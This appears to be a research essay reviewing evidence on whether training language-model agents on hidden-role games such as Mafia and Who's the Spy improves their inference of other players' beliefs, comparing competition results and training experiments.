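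Adding the tone stage then raised GPT-5 mini's score to 0.89 and left the others about the same. Revac chooses a tone after the reviewer has judged the roles, so this stage shouldn't improve those judgements, and the jump suggests that scores can vary a lot over 13 cases. But in the competition, the version with the tone stage won 82.7 per cent of 52 games, while the version without it won 62.4 per cent of 85. The two didn't face identical opponents, but the difference is nearly three standard errors. Revac may have gained more from persuading others than from better inference.

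Its first place is also uncertain. The runner-up won 82.0 per cent of its games, and the gap between their ratings, 13.9 and 7.8, is only about 1.4 times the combined uncertainty. Both ratings are below the starting value of 25, which is hard to reconcile with winning four games in five.

### Training on one kind of game and testing on another

Reinforcement learning had very different results for two entries in the competition. One team trained a small network without a language model to play Blotto, and it won 58.4 per cent of its games after reinforcement learning alone and 78.4 per cent after further training guided by language models. Another team's Mafia agent kept getting worse in self-play, so the team abandoned that stage and entered a version trained only to imitate example games. The team blamed invalid moves, scarce feedback, changing opponents and a language model that leaked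 roles when it put the agent's decisions into words. The two teams used different networks and methods, so hidden roles may not explain the difference.

In2AI used reinforcement learning to train one 8-billion-parameter model on Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames. The model came first overall on those games in both divisions, ahead of a prompted GPT-5. Running the same model on Mafia could test whether its skill transfers to a hidden-role game, but nobody has reported how it plays Mafia.

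*GIFT* comes closest to a controlled experiment. Lyu and colleagues trained separate copies of two sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics, matrix games, tic-tac-toe and Who's the Spy. They then tested every copy on all the games and on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Tic-tac-toe is the only purely competitive game of these, since both players can gain in several of the matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and then for the 7-billion-parameter model.

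| Trained on | Tic-tac-toe | Who's the Spy | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1 / 40 | 2 / 25 | 27.6 / 75.4 |
| Mathematics | 4 / 31 | 9 / 18 | 65.9 / 75.9 |
| Matrix games | 34 / 23 | 14 / 27 | 64.1 / 76.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75 / 78 | 21 / 33 | 64.1 / 76.4 |
| Who's the Spy | 0 / 38 | 33 / 37 | 60.7 / 74.9 |

The larger model played Who's the Spy about as well after training on tic-tac-toe as after training on Who's the Spy itself, but training on Who's the Spy did not improve tic-tac-toe play.

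Training on the hidden-role game gave no special benefit on the social questions either. The larger model's scores all fall within 1.5 points of one another. The smaller model improved greatly whatever it trained on, including mathematics. Its original score of 27.6 per cent was below what random guessing among three options would give, so it probably learned to answer in the required form.

Lyu and colleagues also trained models on several tasks in turn. Adding Who's the Spy to mathematics, matrix games and tic-tac-toe raised the larger model's SocialIQA score from 74.9 to 75.6 but lowered the smaller model's from 67.8 to 66.6.

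These results are evidence against a large general benefit from hidden roles, but the experiment is a weak test of belief inference. SocialIQA's questions are about ordinary motives and reactions rather than who knows what. Who's the Spy is also an unusual hidden-role game, because nobody knows at the start who has the different word, not even the player who has it. The game therefore has no informed minority, and the spy can't set out to deceive before working out that it is the spy.

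Even the success rate in Who's the Spy is hard to interpret. The trained model is one of three civilians three-quarters of the time and the spy otherwise. If the four players eliminated someone at random, its side would win 37.5 per cent of games (3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4). The larger model won 37 per cent after training. It may have done well in one role and badly in the other, but there are no separate figures for each role.

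A better test would use questions about beliefs that a model can't answer by a shortcut. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) shows that several popular tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, include questions that a model can answer this way. The paper also found that, with such cases removed, reinforcement fine-tuning with written reasoning improved models' answers, including on beliefs about beliefs and on datasets outside the training set. The training rewarded correct answers directly, so a model can improve at this without playing any game.

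### Do hidden roles give agents more reason to infer beliefs?

In hidden-role games, the value of a statement depends on whose side the speaker is on. Suppose a villager must choose between two suspects, exactly one of whom is a werewolf, and a third player names one of them. A fellow villager would name the werewolf 80 per cent of the time, while a second werewolf would always name the innocent suspect. If the speaker has a 5/8 chance of being a villager, the advice is right half the time (5/8 × 0.8), which is no better than a coin toss. A listener who knew the speaker's team could follow a villager's advice and toss a coin after a werewolf's, and would be right 69 per cent of the time. In two-player poker, advice can only come from the opponent, so players don't need to work out whose side the speaker is on. A poker player can also use a minimax strategy, which does reasonably well however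 the opponent thinks, but that guarantee doesn't hold when teams are secret.

Mafia itself offers a rough comparison, because the mafiosi know who their opponents are and the villagers don't, while the players, language and rules stay the same. In *MINDGAMES*, one team gave GPT-5 nano a structured way to track beliefs about roles, along with other aids. The model's win rate as a villager rose from 16 to 60 per cent, while its win rate as a mafioso stayed between 88 and 96 per cent. The organisers infer that models find it easier to play an informed role than to make deductions under uncertainty. But the mafioso win rate had little room to rise, and the two sides have different tasks.

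Another team separated GPT-5 mini's assessment of the game from its choice of action, and the model's win rate rose from 8.3 to 75 per cent as the village and from 25 to 62.5 per cent as the mafia. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 12 village games and 8 mafia games, in which case the village's wins would have risen from one to nine.

Purely competitive games can also demand second-order beliefs. A Blotto player might split 20 troops across three battlefields as 7, 7 and 6. An opponent who expects this can send 8, 8 and 4 and take two battlefields. If the first player expects that reply, they can beat it with 9, 5 and 6. Each step requires a guess about what the other player expects, although nobody has a hidden role or speaks. Agents can avoid this reasoning in Blotto too. For instance, RLGaming's fine-tuned agent learned to counter the particular allocations of the opponents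 it had trained with.

In hidden-role games, teams can also follow a convention instead of inferring what other players believe. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyses The Traitors, a television game in which a few secret traitors sit among "faithful" players. As in Mafia without a detective, the faithful could vote at random, but traitors can coordinate their votes and hide among the random ones. The best response for the faithful is to agree that everyone votes for the person on their left. Each player then receives one vote, and anyone who breaks the pattern stands out.

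Conventions of this kind come from having teammates, whether or not the teams are secret. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, Mirakhor found that agents trained on recorded games scored well with familiar partners but much worse with partners who had learned other conventions. He trained agents to predict hidden cards and used those predictions to imagine how a game might have gone differently, which helped the agents adapt to new partners faster. Hanabi has no opponents, so the need to model others comes from cooperating with unfamiliar partners. His thesis also covers Among Us, but with different agents, and includes no purely competitive game.

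Language gives agents another way to avoid inference. Some of the Mafia entrants' models accidentally revealed their roles or their teammates' names in public, and several teams had to separate private reasoning from public speech to prevent this. A villager trained against such opponents could learn to wait for these slips, which can't happen in Blotto because its players exchange no messages.

To isolate the effect of secret teams, researchers could use a card game such as Doppelkopf, in which the two players holding the queens of clubs are partners but usually don't know it at first. They could train one copy of a model with the partners announced and another with the partners kept secret, using the same cards, number of players and rewards. They could then give both copies the same test of belief inference, covering what other players know as well as which side they are on.
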